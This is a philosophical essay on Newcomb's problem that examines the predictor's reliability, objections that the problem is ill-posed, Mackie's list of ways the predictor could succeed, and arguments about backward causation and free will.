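# Predictor reliability, free will and backward causation in Newcomb's problem

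## The problem and what it says about the predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in the theory of rational choice, a player has to decide whether to take one box or two. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the decision and, depending on the forecast, has either put a large prize in one of the boxes or left that box empty. Two principles that most people accept, and that seldom conflict, support opposite choices in this case.

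William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. Robert Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, heard it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Writers on the problem have mostly argued over what the player should do, but some have raised the prior question of whether the story is coherent. It combines a remarkably skilled predictor, a choice that is still open after the prediction is made, and no influence of the choice on the prediction. Whether these are compatible depends a good deal on which details Nozick specified and which he left out.

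### The game and the two arguments

The player faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, the closed box, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the closed box (one-boxing). The predictor forecast this choice earlier, and put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected one-boxing or nothing if it expected two-boxing. The player knows all of this, and the predictor knows that the player knows. Nozick's version hid the contents of both boxes. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) makes the $1,000 box transparent, which is easier to picture and doesn't change the problem, since the player knows what that box holds anyway.

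| | Predictor expected one-boxing (closed box holds $1,000,000) | Predictor expected two-boxing (closed box is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares the two rows one column at a time. The predictor has already acted, so the money is either in the closed box or it isn't. If it is, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so the player should take both boxes, whatever the probability of each column.

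Someone who two-boxes on grounds of dominance fully expects to get only $1,000 and is not trying to outwit the predictor. Nozick made this point in March 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a Scientific American column that Martin Gardner gave over to Nozick's thoughts on readers' letters. Such a person thinks that the choice could never have affected whether they got the million, and that leaving the $1,000 behind as well would be pointless.

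The expected-utility argument starts from the predictor's skill. A player who takes only the closed box will almost certainly get $1,000,000, because the predictor will have foreseen this and put the money in. If the player takes both boxes, the closed one will almost certainly be empty, leaving only $1,000. The player should therefore one-box.

To put numbers on this, let r be the probability that the forecast is right, and suppose that r is the same whichever choice the player makes. The conditional expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes, with each state weighted by its probability given that act. Counting value in dollars:

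- One-boxing: r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × 0 = 1,000,000r
- Two-boxing: r × 1,000 + (1 − r) × 1,001,000 = 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000

One-boxing has a higher average payoff than two-boxing when 1,000,000r exceeds 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, that is, when the predictor's reliability r is above 0.5005. At r = 0.95, the averages are $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. At 0.9, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, they are $900,000 and $101,000.

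The threshold is low. A predictor that is right 51 times in 100 already gives one-boxing the better average, by $510,000 to $491,000. Because the million is a thousand times the sure sum, even a small increase in the chance of getting it is worth more than $1,000. If the closed box could hold only $10,000, the threshold would rise to 0.55. It would also change if extra money mattered less to the player as the amounts grew. William Riker, a political scientist who wrote to the magazine, proposed that one-boxers and two-boxers simply value money differently, but Nozick replied that people who disagree about the boxes may well agree about ordinary gambles for the same sums.

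An obvious way to settle the conflict is to restrict the dominance argument. If we redraw the table with the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither choice dominates, because two-boxing does worse in the first column and better in the second. Perhaps dominance applies only where the probabilities of the columns stay the same whatever the player does. In the original table they do not, since one-boxing makes it likely that the million is there. Nozick stated this rule in 1969, and many of the magazine's readers arrived at it too. He rejected it because of cases like the following, which Gardner's column repeats.

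A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died of an inherited disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and the gene for it also gives its carriers an inclination toward scholarship. T had neither the gene nor the inclination. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore play baseball. His father's identity was settled long ago, and a career in baseball would lower his estimate of his risk of the disease without lowering the risk itself.

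Nozick thought that what matters is whether the act influences the state, and that a statistical link between them is not enough to set dominance aside. He concluded, with some unease, that dominance holds in Newcomb's problem too. He was cautious about the analogy, writing that a clear case does not settle an unclear one unless one can also explain why the unclear case is unclear. He also admitted in a note to the 1969 essay that the example is not quite sound, because the man's *preference* for the academic life should be as good a sign of the gene as his choosing it, in which case he learns nothing new from the choice.

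Decision theorists have since split into two schools over this disagreement. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it is evidence for, and usually one-box. Causal decision theorists judge an act by what it causes, and two-box.

### What Nozick stipulates, and what he leaves open

Both arguments depend on the predictor, so the exact wording of Nozick's description matters. He asks the reader to imagine "enormous confidence" in its powers and gives a track record to justify it. As he words it, the predictor has often correctly predicted this player's choices in other situations and has never, as far as the player knows, been wrong about them. It has also often been right about other people in this same game, many of them similar to the player, but Nozick doesn't say it has never been wrong about them. From all this the player concludes that the coming prediction is "almost certainly"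 correct.

That phrase is the closest Nozick comes to giving a figure. The 0.9 in Schmidtz and Wright is their own interpretation, as they acknowledge, and the r in the calculation above is also an interpretation. "Almost certainly" leaves room for error, so the predictor in the 1969 essay is reliable but not assumed to be infallible. An infallible predictor is a different case that raises more problems.

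The problem is also described as happening in a fixed order, with the forecast first, then the filling of the box, then the choice. Some readers of Scientific American asked whether the predictor made its forecast before or after they started thinking about the problem. If it was after, they would try to settle on one box while the predictor was watching, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last moment. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

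If the predictor expects the player to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin or by letting the colour of the next object in sight decide, it leaves the closed box empty. A player who is going to toss a coin can therefore expect at most $1,000. Without this rule, a player could leave the decision to a coin, and the predictor would need to predict the result of the toss as well as the player's behaviour.

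Nozick says almost nothing about how the predictor makes its predictions. He suggests a friendly being from another planet with an advanced science. In the 1974 column, the being is a graduate student from that planet who is testing a theory of terrestrial psychology and measures the player's brain before making a forecast. Nozick adds that the reader may instead imagine that the being is God. The graduate student relies on evidence about the player's present state and could be wrong, whereas God, on many accounts, needs no evidence and cannot be wrong. This difference hardly matters for Nozick's purpose, because he wants a case where two principles of choice conflict, and any of these predictors would produce one. In a note, he also sets aside the possibility of influence backwards in time.

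### How people have answered

Gardner presented the problem in Scientific American in July 1973, and Nozick read more than 650 pages of readers' letters about it. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking only the closed box, 37 favored taking both, and five recommended some form of cheating. One of those five, from Robert Pitkin, imagined a numerologist who scans the boxes first and never opens an empty one. Another 13 writers thought the problem's conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four held that the predictor cannot exist because assuming it does leads to a contradiction.

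Of the 148, 17, or about one in nine, rejected the problem itself. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the player's eyes before the choice, and that gathering this knowledge would take something faster than light. This objection is fair against a predictor that must get every detail right, but it is much weaker against one that forecasts a single yes-or-no decision from what the player is like. The two arguments still conflict even if that predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. Another objection was that decisions someone can predict with near certainty are not free, so the player makes no genuine choice, although the problem says otherwise. Nozick found this hard to maintain, because the being appears to predict precisely the player's choices.

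Letters to a magazine are a poor sample of opinion, and these writers had read a case for each side before they wrote. Better data exist for philosophers. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, including Newcomb's problem. Of the 1,071 who answered that question, 39.0% favored two-boxing, 31.2% favored one-boxing, and 30.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer, more than for any other question on the survey's main list. Decision theorists favored two-boxing by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the same data by field, shows that 73% of 48 decision theorists favored two boxes and 21% favored one.

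The philosophers thus favor the opposite answer from the magazine readers, though by a modest margin. The survey doesn't show how many philosophers think the problem is ill-posed (contradictory, or too incomplete to have an answer), because its "other" category combines all answers except the two standard ones. Nozick's tally counts letters expressing this view separately, though the letters are a flawed sample.

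Experiments with non-philosophers suggest that people's answers depend on how they think the predictor works. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier trials. In 1979 MacCrimmon and Larson found 17 of 19 participants willing to one-box, but it was unclear whether the participants understood that their choice could not affect the prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to remove that doubt in 1992 by replacing the mysterious being with a computer program that predicted choices from an existing database, and 65% of their 40 participants still took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* adds two new studies. A majority one-boxed in the first and a majority two-boxed in the second. The paper attributes the difference to the second study's better control over belief in backward causation, the idea that a cause can come later than its effect. That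 explanation is tentative, and other differences between the studies may have contributed. It is plausible, though, because someone who suspects that their choice can affect what was already put in the box has a good reason to leave the $1,000.

Schmidtz and Wright deliberately give much the same advice. They would take both boxes if they knew their choice did not affect the contents, and only the closed box if they could not rule out an effect. They think the payoffs and probabilities together are not enough to decide the choice, because the player can know all the numbers without knowing what explains them.

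### Three questions about the predictor

A reliability figure such as "right 90 percent of the time" is ambiguous. It might mean that the predictor foresaw the choice of 90 percent of the players who one-box, or that 90 percent of the players it expects to one-box do so. Isaac Levi pointed out in 1975 that one does not follow from the other. The calculation above needs the first, the probability of the forecast given the choice, and Nozick's description, which uses the phrase "almost certainly", does not clearly give it.

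Even a clear figure for the predictor's reliability would not explain where that reliability comes from. A long run of correct forecasts could come from an earlier state of the player that produces both the forecast and the choice, or from trickery, luck or backward causation. J. L. Mackie pressed this question, and it matters to the dominance argument, which depends on the assumption that nothing the player does now can change what is in the box.

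Some of the letter-writers thought that near-certain prediction rules out choice. Most philosophers would disagree, since 59% of those who answered the free-will question in the same survey accept or lean towards compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if earlier causes determined it. But the objection becomes harder to dismiss as prediction approaches certainty, because a player facing a predictor that cannot err may have only two of the table's four outcomes to choose between.

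## Does the description fix a decision problem?

Nozick states the options and payoffs exactly but is vaguer about the probabilities. Levi, in *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975), objected that several sets of probabilities fit the description and they don't all favor the same choice.

### What "usually right" can mean

Someone who calls the predictor usually right could mean any of three things:

- Overall accuracy: most of its predictions are correct.
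- The probability of the choice given the prediction: most players it expects to one-box do so, and most players it expects to two-box do so.
- The probability of the prediction given the choice: it foresaw the choice of most players who one-box, and of most players who two-box.

The expected-utility argument needs the probability of the prediction given the choice. Let p be the probability that the million is in the closed box if the player one-boxes, and q the probability that it is there if the player two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000p on average and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000, so one-boxing has the higher expected value only if p − q is greater than 0.001. A predictor that foresees most choices of both kinds makes p high and q low, and expected utility then conflicts with dominance. Neither high overall accuracy nor a high probability of the choice given the prediction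 guarantees that p − q is greater than 0.001.

Two invented examples (neither is Levi's) show how this can happen. Suppose 950 of 1,000 players take both boxes, and the predictor predicts "both" every time. It is right 95% of the time, but it never puts the million in the box. All 50 one-boxers get nothing and all 950 two-boxers get $1,000. Both p and q are zero, so taking both boxes maximizes expected utility and is also the dominant choice.

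That predictor has no skill, and it never predicts one-boxing at all. So consider one that makes both predictions over 100,000 games and is right nine times in ten whichever it makes:

| | Player takes one box | Player takes both boxes | Predictions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor expects one box (99,990 games) | 89,991 | 9,999 | 90% |
| Predictor expects both boxes (10 games) | 1 | 9 | 90% |
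| Average payoff | $999,989 | $1,000,101 | |

Two-boxers do better here by about $112 on average. The predictor foresaw the choice of only nine of the 10,008 players who took both boxes, and it put the million in the closed box for the rest. A player who knew these figures would have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

Both examples work because one of the choices is about as rare as the predictor's mistakes. In the first, 5% of players one-box and 5% of predictions are wrong. In the second, 10.008% of players two-box and 10% of predictions are wrong. Let e be the share of predictions that are wrong and m the share of players who make the rarer choice. Even if the predictor were wrong only about players who made the rarer choice, p − q could not fall below 1 − e/m. With 5% mistakes and a third of players making the rarer choice, the gap is at least 0.85, far larger than the gap required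 to favor one-boxing. The letters to Scientific American and the survey of philosophers suggest that neither choice is nearly as rare as the examples require.

A defender of Nozick can also reply that his wording, read naturally, supplies the right probabilities. The player is almost certain that the predictor is right about the choice they are about to make, and Nozick applies this near-certainty to each option in his argument for one-boxing. Schmidtz and Wright likewise read their figure of 0.9 as the probability of a correct prediction given each choice.

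I think this reply succeeds as a reading of Nozick, but it doesn't make Levi's distinction pointless.

 

Later writers often state the problem more loosely. Slezak describes a demon that makes "correct predictions 95 percent of the time", which is also true of the predictor that always says "both". Stating that the predictor is very likely to have foreseen the player's choice, whichever choice that is, fixes the description. The estimate from e and m is less help to Levi, who holds in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that people cannot assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating.

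### One story, two games

Even with that repair, two physicists have argued, the story leaves out something more basic. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, claim that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. (Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take only the closed box.) Their argument concerns the joint probability of choice and prediction, meaning the probabilities of the four possible combinations. There are two ways to split it:

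- P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction given choice) × P(choice)
- P(choice and prediction) = P(choice given prediction) × P(prediction)

Both equations hold for any pair of events. The disagreement is over which parts the player controls and which the predictor controls.

| | One-boxer's game | Two-boxer's game |
|---|---|---|
| The player controls | the probability of each choice | the probability of each choice given the prediction, which must be the same for both predictions |
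| The predictor controls | the probability of each prediction given the choice | the probability of each prediction |
| Best choice | one-boxing, if the predictor is accurate enough | two-boxing, whatever the predictor does |

In the one-boxer's game, the predictor's accuracy is fixed and the player can only decide how likely they are to take one box or both. With a perfect predictor, taking one box for certain yields $1,000,000. In the two-boxer's game, the chance that the million is in the opaque box is fixed, and the player's choice is statistically independent of it. Taking both boxes then adds $1,000, whatever that chance is.

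Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games are incompatible. Suppose the predictor foresees 90% of choices of each kind, and the player is equally likely to take one box or two. The player then takes both boxes 90% of the time when the prediction is "both", but only 10% of the time when it is "one". The two-boxer's game requires the choice to be independent of the prediction, and here it isn't. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless the player is certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford therefore call the stipulation of perfect prediction a "red herring".

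In the fuller version of their paper, Wolpert and Benford try the possible combinations of the two games to see whether a hybrid fits the story better. Giving the player the powers of the one-boxer's game and the predictor those of the two-boxer's game produces the two-boxer's game again. The reverse combination rules out some strategies that the player is supposed to be free to choose. They conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed", and that once we specify the game, expected utility gives a single answer and does not conflict with dominance.

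They also put the "prediction" after the choice and find that the mathematics stays the same. In this version, the one-boxer fears that the being can see the choice, while the two-boxer is sure of hiding it completely.

*Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, a later Synthese paper by Li and Zenker, defends the same approach and offers a correction to the proof. Their version uses the symmetry of statistical independence. If the prediction makes no difference to the probability of the choice, then the choice makes no difference to the probability of the prediction. Li and Zenker say that two-boxers accept this independence, while one-boxers deny it because the predictor is accurate. Li and Zenker blame the disagreement on missing causal information in Nozick's description, and think that adding it would leave one rational choice.

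The mathematics is sound, but most two-boxers don't hold the view attributed to them. They say the choice does not *cause* the prediction, which is compatible with a strong correlation between the two. The two-boxer described earlier, who expects to leave with $1,000, accepts the correlation. Nozick's point that a statistical link is not enough to set dominance aside would be unnecessary if the choice and the prediction were statistically independent.

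This combination would result if an earlier state of the player caused both the prediction and the choice. Wolpert and Benford's two games contain only the choice and the prediction, so neither game represents such a common cause.

Li and Zenker are right that Nozick doesn't say what makes the predictions match the choices. But evidential decision theorists need only p and q to reach their answer, and causal decision theorists need only the assurance that the choice doesn't affect the box's contents. The missing explanation matters mainly to a player who doubts that assurance, as Schmidtz and Wright would if they could not rule out an effect.

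### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

A more radical objection is that nobody can even understand the situation. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that any attempt to describe what the player believes goes on forever. Their complaint differs from Mackie's, who argued that the situation cannot occur. It proceeds as follows:

1. Imagine a player who faces the two boxes but has no belief that their contents depend on a prediction. This player should obviously take both, having no reason to leave $1,000 behind. This is not yet Newcomb's problem.
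2. The player must therefore believe that the predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take. But take in which circumstances? They can't be the circumstances of step 1, where the belief is missing.
3. They must be circumstances in which the player believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes they will take. This answer ends with the same phrase, so the same question arises again, and so on without end.
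4. We could stop by letting "how many boxes they will take" simply mean "two". But then the player believes that the predictor expected two-boxing and left the closed box empty, and taking both is again the obvious choice.

Maitzen and Wilson conclude that, unless two-boxing is trivially correct, a full description of the player's circumstances would be infinitely long. Nobody can understand such a description, so nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it. They think this holds regardless of the predictor's reliability, its method or the amount of money in the boxes.

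One objection they consider is that the problem doesn't need a prediction. The player only has to accept that the million is probably there if they one-box and probably absent if they two-box, and that their choice doesn't influence the contents. These probabilities are again the values of p and q.

One of Maitzen and Wilson's two answers is that the player needs some reason to hold such a puzzling set of beliefs, and the story of the predictor is supposed to provide it. They note that some people sympathize with one-boxing but not with the matching choice in the genetic cases, which have a correlation but no predictor.

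Their other answer is that the regress returns. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so it is undefined if B has zero probability. They say a rational player gives one-boxing zero probability unless the player already accepts that the million is probably there if they one-box. But the player can accept this only if the conditional probability is defined, which requires giving one-boxing a probability above zero.

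This shows that the two attitudes depend on each other, but not that nobody can hold them both. An undecided player might give one-boxing a probability of 0.5, made up of 0.45 for one-boxing with the million there and 0.05 for one-boxing with the box empty. The probability of the million given one-boxing is then 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.9. The player has both of the required attitudes and didn't need to adopt either one first.

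The main regress has a similar weakness. The player can identify the predicted choice as the one they will make at this table in the next few minutes, without listing every belief they will have when they make it. They will believe in the prediction when they choose, but the description doesn't have to say so, just as we can understand "the winner's name is in this envelope" without knowing who won. Maitzen and Wilson reject "those circumstances" as an answer to their question, but pointing to a particular occasion is an ordinary way of saying which one we mean.

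Game theorists often assume that both players know the rules, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Maitzen and Wilson say in a note that it is not clear this regress makes such games incomprehensible, and they rest their parallel objection to the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma on a different regress. This concession weakens their case, because by their own account an endless series of beliefs about beliefs is not enough to make a situation unintelligible.

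### Is the choice like the Liar paradox?

Maitzen and Wilson compare Newcomb's problem to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false". On one view of the Liar, each word makes sense but the whole sentence fails to say anything. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks they are close to the truth but draw the wrong lesson. He argues that the Liar is troubling because we understand it and it seems to be both true and false. He regards the regress as a symptom of the same kind of self-reference. He also rejects Levi's diagnosis, because he thinks Newcomb's problem is perfectly clear but paradoxical.

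Slezak pictures the player as playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against themselves, with the predictor as a mirror. To decide, the player has to consider what the predictor expected, which means considering their own decision. He puts the contradiction in two statements:

- I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts.
- The demon predicts whatever I choose.

Together the statements imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose, which is impossible. But Slezak's first statement is not part of Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers take both boxes whatever the predictor expected, and one-boxers hope the predictor predicted their choice correctly. Only a player determined to defy the prediction satisfies the statement, and such a player would first have to find out what the prediction was.

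Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, defines a kind of paradoxical choice in which choosing any of the options means breaking the rule that guides the choice. In a puzzle he published in 1983, Adam can win $100 at checkers, but his opponent promises him $1,000 if he plays irrationally. Losing on purpose looks irrational, but if it earns $1,000 it is sensible, so it doesn't qualify for the bonus. If playing to win would then earn him the bonus, that is sensible too, so it doesn't qualify either.

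Newcomb's problem doesn't pass this test under either of the usual rules. A player who follows dominance can obey that rule by taking both boxes, and a player who maximizes conditional expected utility can obey that one by taking one box. Every option breaks a rule only if the player tries to follow both rules at once, which is the conflict Nozick described.

A better comparison may be the sentence "This sentence is true". It refers to itself, but we can call it true or false without contradiction. Similarly, the player can consistently take one box if one was predicted, or both if both were predicted. The self-reference leaves open which of these happens, and the player settles it by choosing.

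In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) defends the problem's legitimacy against Slezak and against Maitzen and Wilson. He compares it to the toxin puzzle, in which a person wins a prize for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not they actually drink it. Burgess argues that in both cases someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. Before the prediction, a player would have reason to intend to one-box, since the intention could lead the predictor to put the million in, but the player would no longer have that reason after the prediction.

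Slezak had already attacked an earlier version of this idea, arguing that a reliable predictor would foresee any plan to commit to one box and then take two. That is a good reason to expect the plan to fail, but it doesn't show that the situation is contradictory, because a plan can fail in a coherent situation.

Slezak also thinks it is a mistake to look for a plausible cause of the predictor's success. He considers an occult link between choice and prediction essential to the story, and borrows the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey's later comparison of Newcomb problems to Escher's endless staircase. But Nozick never stipulates an occult link. He leaves the predictor's method open, and one of his own predictors measures the player's brain.

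Slezak himself proposes something similar. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. He suggests detecting this activity with scalp electrodes, then filling the box or leaving it empty before the player consciously decides. The electrodes might not reveal *which* choice is coming. But Slezak says the experiment would present the player with exactly the same choice problem, and if an experiment could do that, the problem cannot be contradictory.

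## Mackie's question: how could the predictor succeed?

Measuring the player's brain is one way to foresee the choice. J. L. Mackie, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to list all the ways there could be. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, starts from the predictor's unbroken record, considers the possible explanations of it, and works out what the player should do if each is true. He held that the player needs to know whether the contents of the closed box causally depend on the choice, and that probabilities alone don't settle this. (He also cut the prize to $10,000, because nearly anyone could make good use of that much, while a million dollars might be a curse.)

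### Ten ways to succeed

| How the predictor succeeds | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| It always fills the closed box, and a hidden trapdoor removes the money if the player goes for both | Take one box |
| The choice causes the earlier prediction | Take one box |
| It learns from each round of a repeated game what to expect in the next | Take one box |
| It reads character without error, and the player still has time to shape theirs | Become a one-boxer beforehand |
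| It reads character, but players can systematically fool it | Seem to be a one-boxer, then take both |
| It hypnotizes every player into the choice it has prepared for | Advice is idle |
| It has an infallible psychology, and the player's character is already fixed | Advice is idle |
| It has been very lucky | Take both |
| It uses hypnosis that a few players can break free from | Take both |
| It uses a very good psychology that a few players can fool | Take both |

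With a trapdoor or backward causation, taking both boxes makes the player lose the prize, so nobody disputes that one-boxing is right. In repeated play, however, today's box is already full or empty, but taking both boxes today teaches the predictor to leave the box empty tomorrow. A player who knew that this was the last round would not have that reason to leave the $1,000.

If the predictor judges players by their character, Mackie's advice applies before the predictor has formed its view. If players can fool it, the best plan is to look like a one-boxer, perhaps even to start out intending to take one box, and then switch to taking both at the last minute. Over several games, this player would have to seem reformed each time and then give in to temptation again.

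A hypnotized player would do better to take both boxes but can't. A player facing an infallible psychologist already has the character that will produce the choice, so Mackie sees no point in recommending either choice. He says such choices are not open, meaning that reasoning about what to do can no longer influence them. Openness of this kind need not be the same as free will in some deeper sense.

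If the predictor has only been lucky, the player has no reason to expect another success. A player who really has broken free of the hypnosis, or can fool the psychologist, has no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Mackie adds that taking both boxes is much harder when the closed box is full. A full box usually means the predictor has hypnotized the player into one-boxing or has correctly judged them to be a one-boxer.

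Nozick's story seems to require that the choice is open, that the predictor's success is no accident, and that the choice has no effect on the box. Every explanation in the table gives up at least one of these. This includes the methods that fail on rare occasions, because they work only when the choice is closed. Mackie concluded that the paradoxical situation, as Nozick intended it, is of a kind that "simply cannot occur".

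### Can a predictable choice be open?

This argument works only if the list is complete. One case it omits is a predictor who runs a conscious simulation of the player that can't tell whether it is the real player or the copy. The copy's choice determines what goes into the real box by ordinary forward causation, so a player who might be the copy has a causal reason to take one box. Mackie could add this case to the table without changing his conclusion, since here too the choice may affect the box.

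A more damaging case comes from chess, where a player can often foresee an opponent's reply because it is the only good move and the opponent is strong enough to find it. The forecast succeeds because the opponent reasons well, so it would be odd to call the reply closed to reasoning. A predictor might likewise foresee the choice of boxes by knowing which arguments the player finds convincing. The player's character would then produce the choice through deliberation. The choice would be open in Mackie's sense and the predictor's success would be no accident, but the choice would still have no effect on the box's contents.

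In Mackie's table, this predictor fits only under infallible psychology or its fallible version, and he treats a choice as closed if such a predictor correctly foresees it. But advice isn't pointless if it helps to produce the choice. A player who had heard a better argument might have chosen differently, and the predictor would have had to foresee that too. Calling the choice closed just because an earlier state settled it assumes what compatibilists deny. Mackie's verdict on hypnosis seems right, though, because hypnosis bypasses the player's reasoning.

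thiagovscoelho (2025), in *Against Newcomb*, a blog post, defends Mackie's conclusion with a dilemma. If the link between prediction and choice bypasses deliberation, the player has no decision to make. If deliberation could still go either way, the player can't know that the prediction will match the choice without first knowing the choice. The second half of this is doubtful. Someone can know that two copies of today's newspaper carry the same headline without having read either, because they know that one press printed both.

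### Could the choice cause the prediction?

Mackie called backward causation an extravagant assumption, and Nozick set it aside. A 1964 example by Michael Dummett, retold in Schmidt's *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (1998), makes the idea seem less strange. The young men of a tribe travel for two days, hunt lions for two days to prove their courage, and spend two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after four. In his experience, the men have been brave when he danced and not when he didn't. He doesn't yet know how this hunt went, and whether he dances seems to be up to him, so it makes sense to him to carry on. Newcomb's player has much the same evidence about one-boxing and the million.

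Huw Price develops the practical side of this example in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), which starts from Newcomb problems and argues for a modest subjectivism about causation. He and Peter Menzies had earlier proposed that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about the second. On that view, a player who regards one-boxing as an effective means of getting the million already regards it as a cause. *The philosopher's paradox* lists both Price and Dummett as one-boxers.

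An obvious objection is that Nozick's would-be academic could then treat a baseball career as a means of avoiding the inherited disease. Menzies and Price reply that we should assess the probabilities as if the act began with the agent and had no earlier cause. On that assumption, the career is no longer linked to the gene. But if the predictor succeeds by reading an earlier state of the player, one-boxing seems to lose its link to the million too.

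The best-known objection to backward causation is that someone could wait to see whether the supposed effect had occurred and then prevent its cause. Max Black made a version of this objection in 1956. In Newcomb's problem, the player would look into the closed box, see the million and take both boxes. *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction* argues that Black failed to show that backward causation is impossible. His objection is strongest when someone can learn of the effect in time to interfere, and neither Dummett's chief nor Newcomb's player can do that.

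William Newcomb saw a different difficulty. Suppose the predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper in the closed box, and the player gets the million only if the number is prime. The predictor writes a prime if and only if it expects one-boxing. Newcomb wondered how a choice could determine whether a number is prime. Nozick answered in Gardner's column that it doesn't have to. A believer in backward causation thinks only that the choice affects which number the predictor wrote, such as 7 or 8, not whether that number is prime.

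In *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), William Lane Craig, a philosopher of religion, takes the predictor to be God. He thinks the prediction can depend on the later choice without being its effect. If the player were to take both boxes, God would have believed this beforehand and left the closed box empty. If the player were to take only the closed box, God would have believed that and put the million in it. Craig concludes that the player should take only the closed box. Nozick had already accepted this answer for a predictor that sees the future as a bystander sees the present.

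Mackie objects that this reasoning requires backward causation. Craig replies that the objection confuses causing something with making a statement true. He argues that the statement "the player will take one box" was true yesterday because of what the player does today, and that God knows all true statements. Craig also uses this to defend free will, because God's knowledge of the choice implies that the player *will* not choose otherwise, but not that the player *could* not.

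This explains why the statement is true, but God also has to put money in a box. If what God did yesterday depends on today's choice, and no earlier state of the player explains why the two match, it is hard to see how the dependence differs from causation. Craig can say that an omniscient being needs no mechanism, but Nozick's graduate student from another planet does need one.

Craig's argument also depends on how we read "if the player were to take both boxes". David Lewis, a two-boxer, holds the past fixed, so a player who takes both boxes would have been $1,000 poorer had they taken only one. Terence Horgan holds the predictor's accuracy fixed and lets the past differ, which favors one-boxing. Horgan later called the dispute a "hopeless stalemate", though Craig thinks he conceded too much.

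### Schmidt's dwarfs

Schmidt tried to refute Mackie's claim that the case "simply cannot occur" with a physically plausible example that involves no time machines or faster-than-light signals. In his story, a philosopher finds two open boxes and a note. One box contains a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty, but according to the note it contains a cheque too small to see, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The philosopher has one minute to take the £1,000 cheque or leave it to burn. Whoever wrote the note has already predicted the decision and filled in the tiny cheque accordingly.

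The writers are dwarfs, who consist of particles far smaller than those in a human body. Their method depends on two time limits:

1. The dwarfs measure the particles in and around a person so precisely that, in a deterministic world, they can calculate what the person will do up to 24 hours ahead.
2. They predict the philosopher's decision 24 hours before the deadline and put the tiny cheque in the box.
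3. They can also push human-sized particles slightly, which is how they make notes and set fire to cheques. But a push takes at least 24 hours and one minute to have a noticeable effect.

Because of the delay, the dwarfs can't upset their own forecasts or tell the philosopher the amount in time, and human physicists have no instruments that could detect it. On the first birthday the philosopher suspects a joke, takes the £1,000 and gets nothing else. Over the next year, thousands of people report playing, and all those who left the £1,000 received the million. On the second birthday the philosopher stares at the boxes until the £1,000 cheque bursts into flames, and then collects £1,000,000 from the bank.

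The philosopher had asked the dwarfs about George Schlesinger's imagined observer, who sees both amounts and would recommend taking everything. They reply that, as far as they know, no such observer exists, and they advise leaving the £1,000.

Schmidt sees reasons both for and against calling this backward causation. No matter or energy travels into the past, and an earlier arrangement of particles leads to both the decision and the amount on the cheque. But leaving the £1,000 looks like a means of getting the million, and a means is normally one of the causes of what it achieves.

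People would also hold the player responsible. Schmidt imagines a version in which tiny robots kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. A player who knows this takes the money anyway, and a court convicts them of murder. A dwarf technician might trace the decision and the killing back to the same particles, but Schmidt expects most people in such a world to say that the player's greed caused the earlier death. He claims backward causation only in this everyday human sense.

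He also argues that these influences can't produce a paradox like that of killing one's own grandfather. A human choice can affect the past only on the dwarfs' scale, and only up to 24 hours back. An event on that scale takes at least 24 hours and one minute to affect anything on the human scale. Any causal chain that goes back and returns therefore arrives at least a minute after the choice that began it, too late to prevent that choice. Black's objection fails for the same reason.

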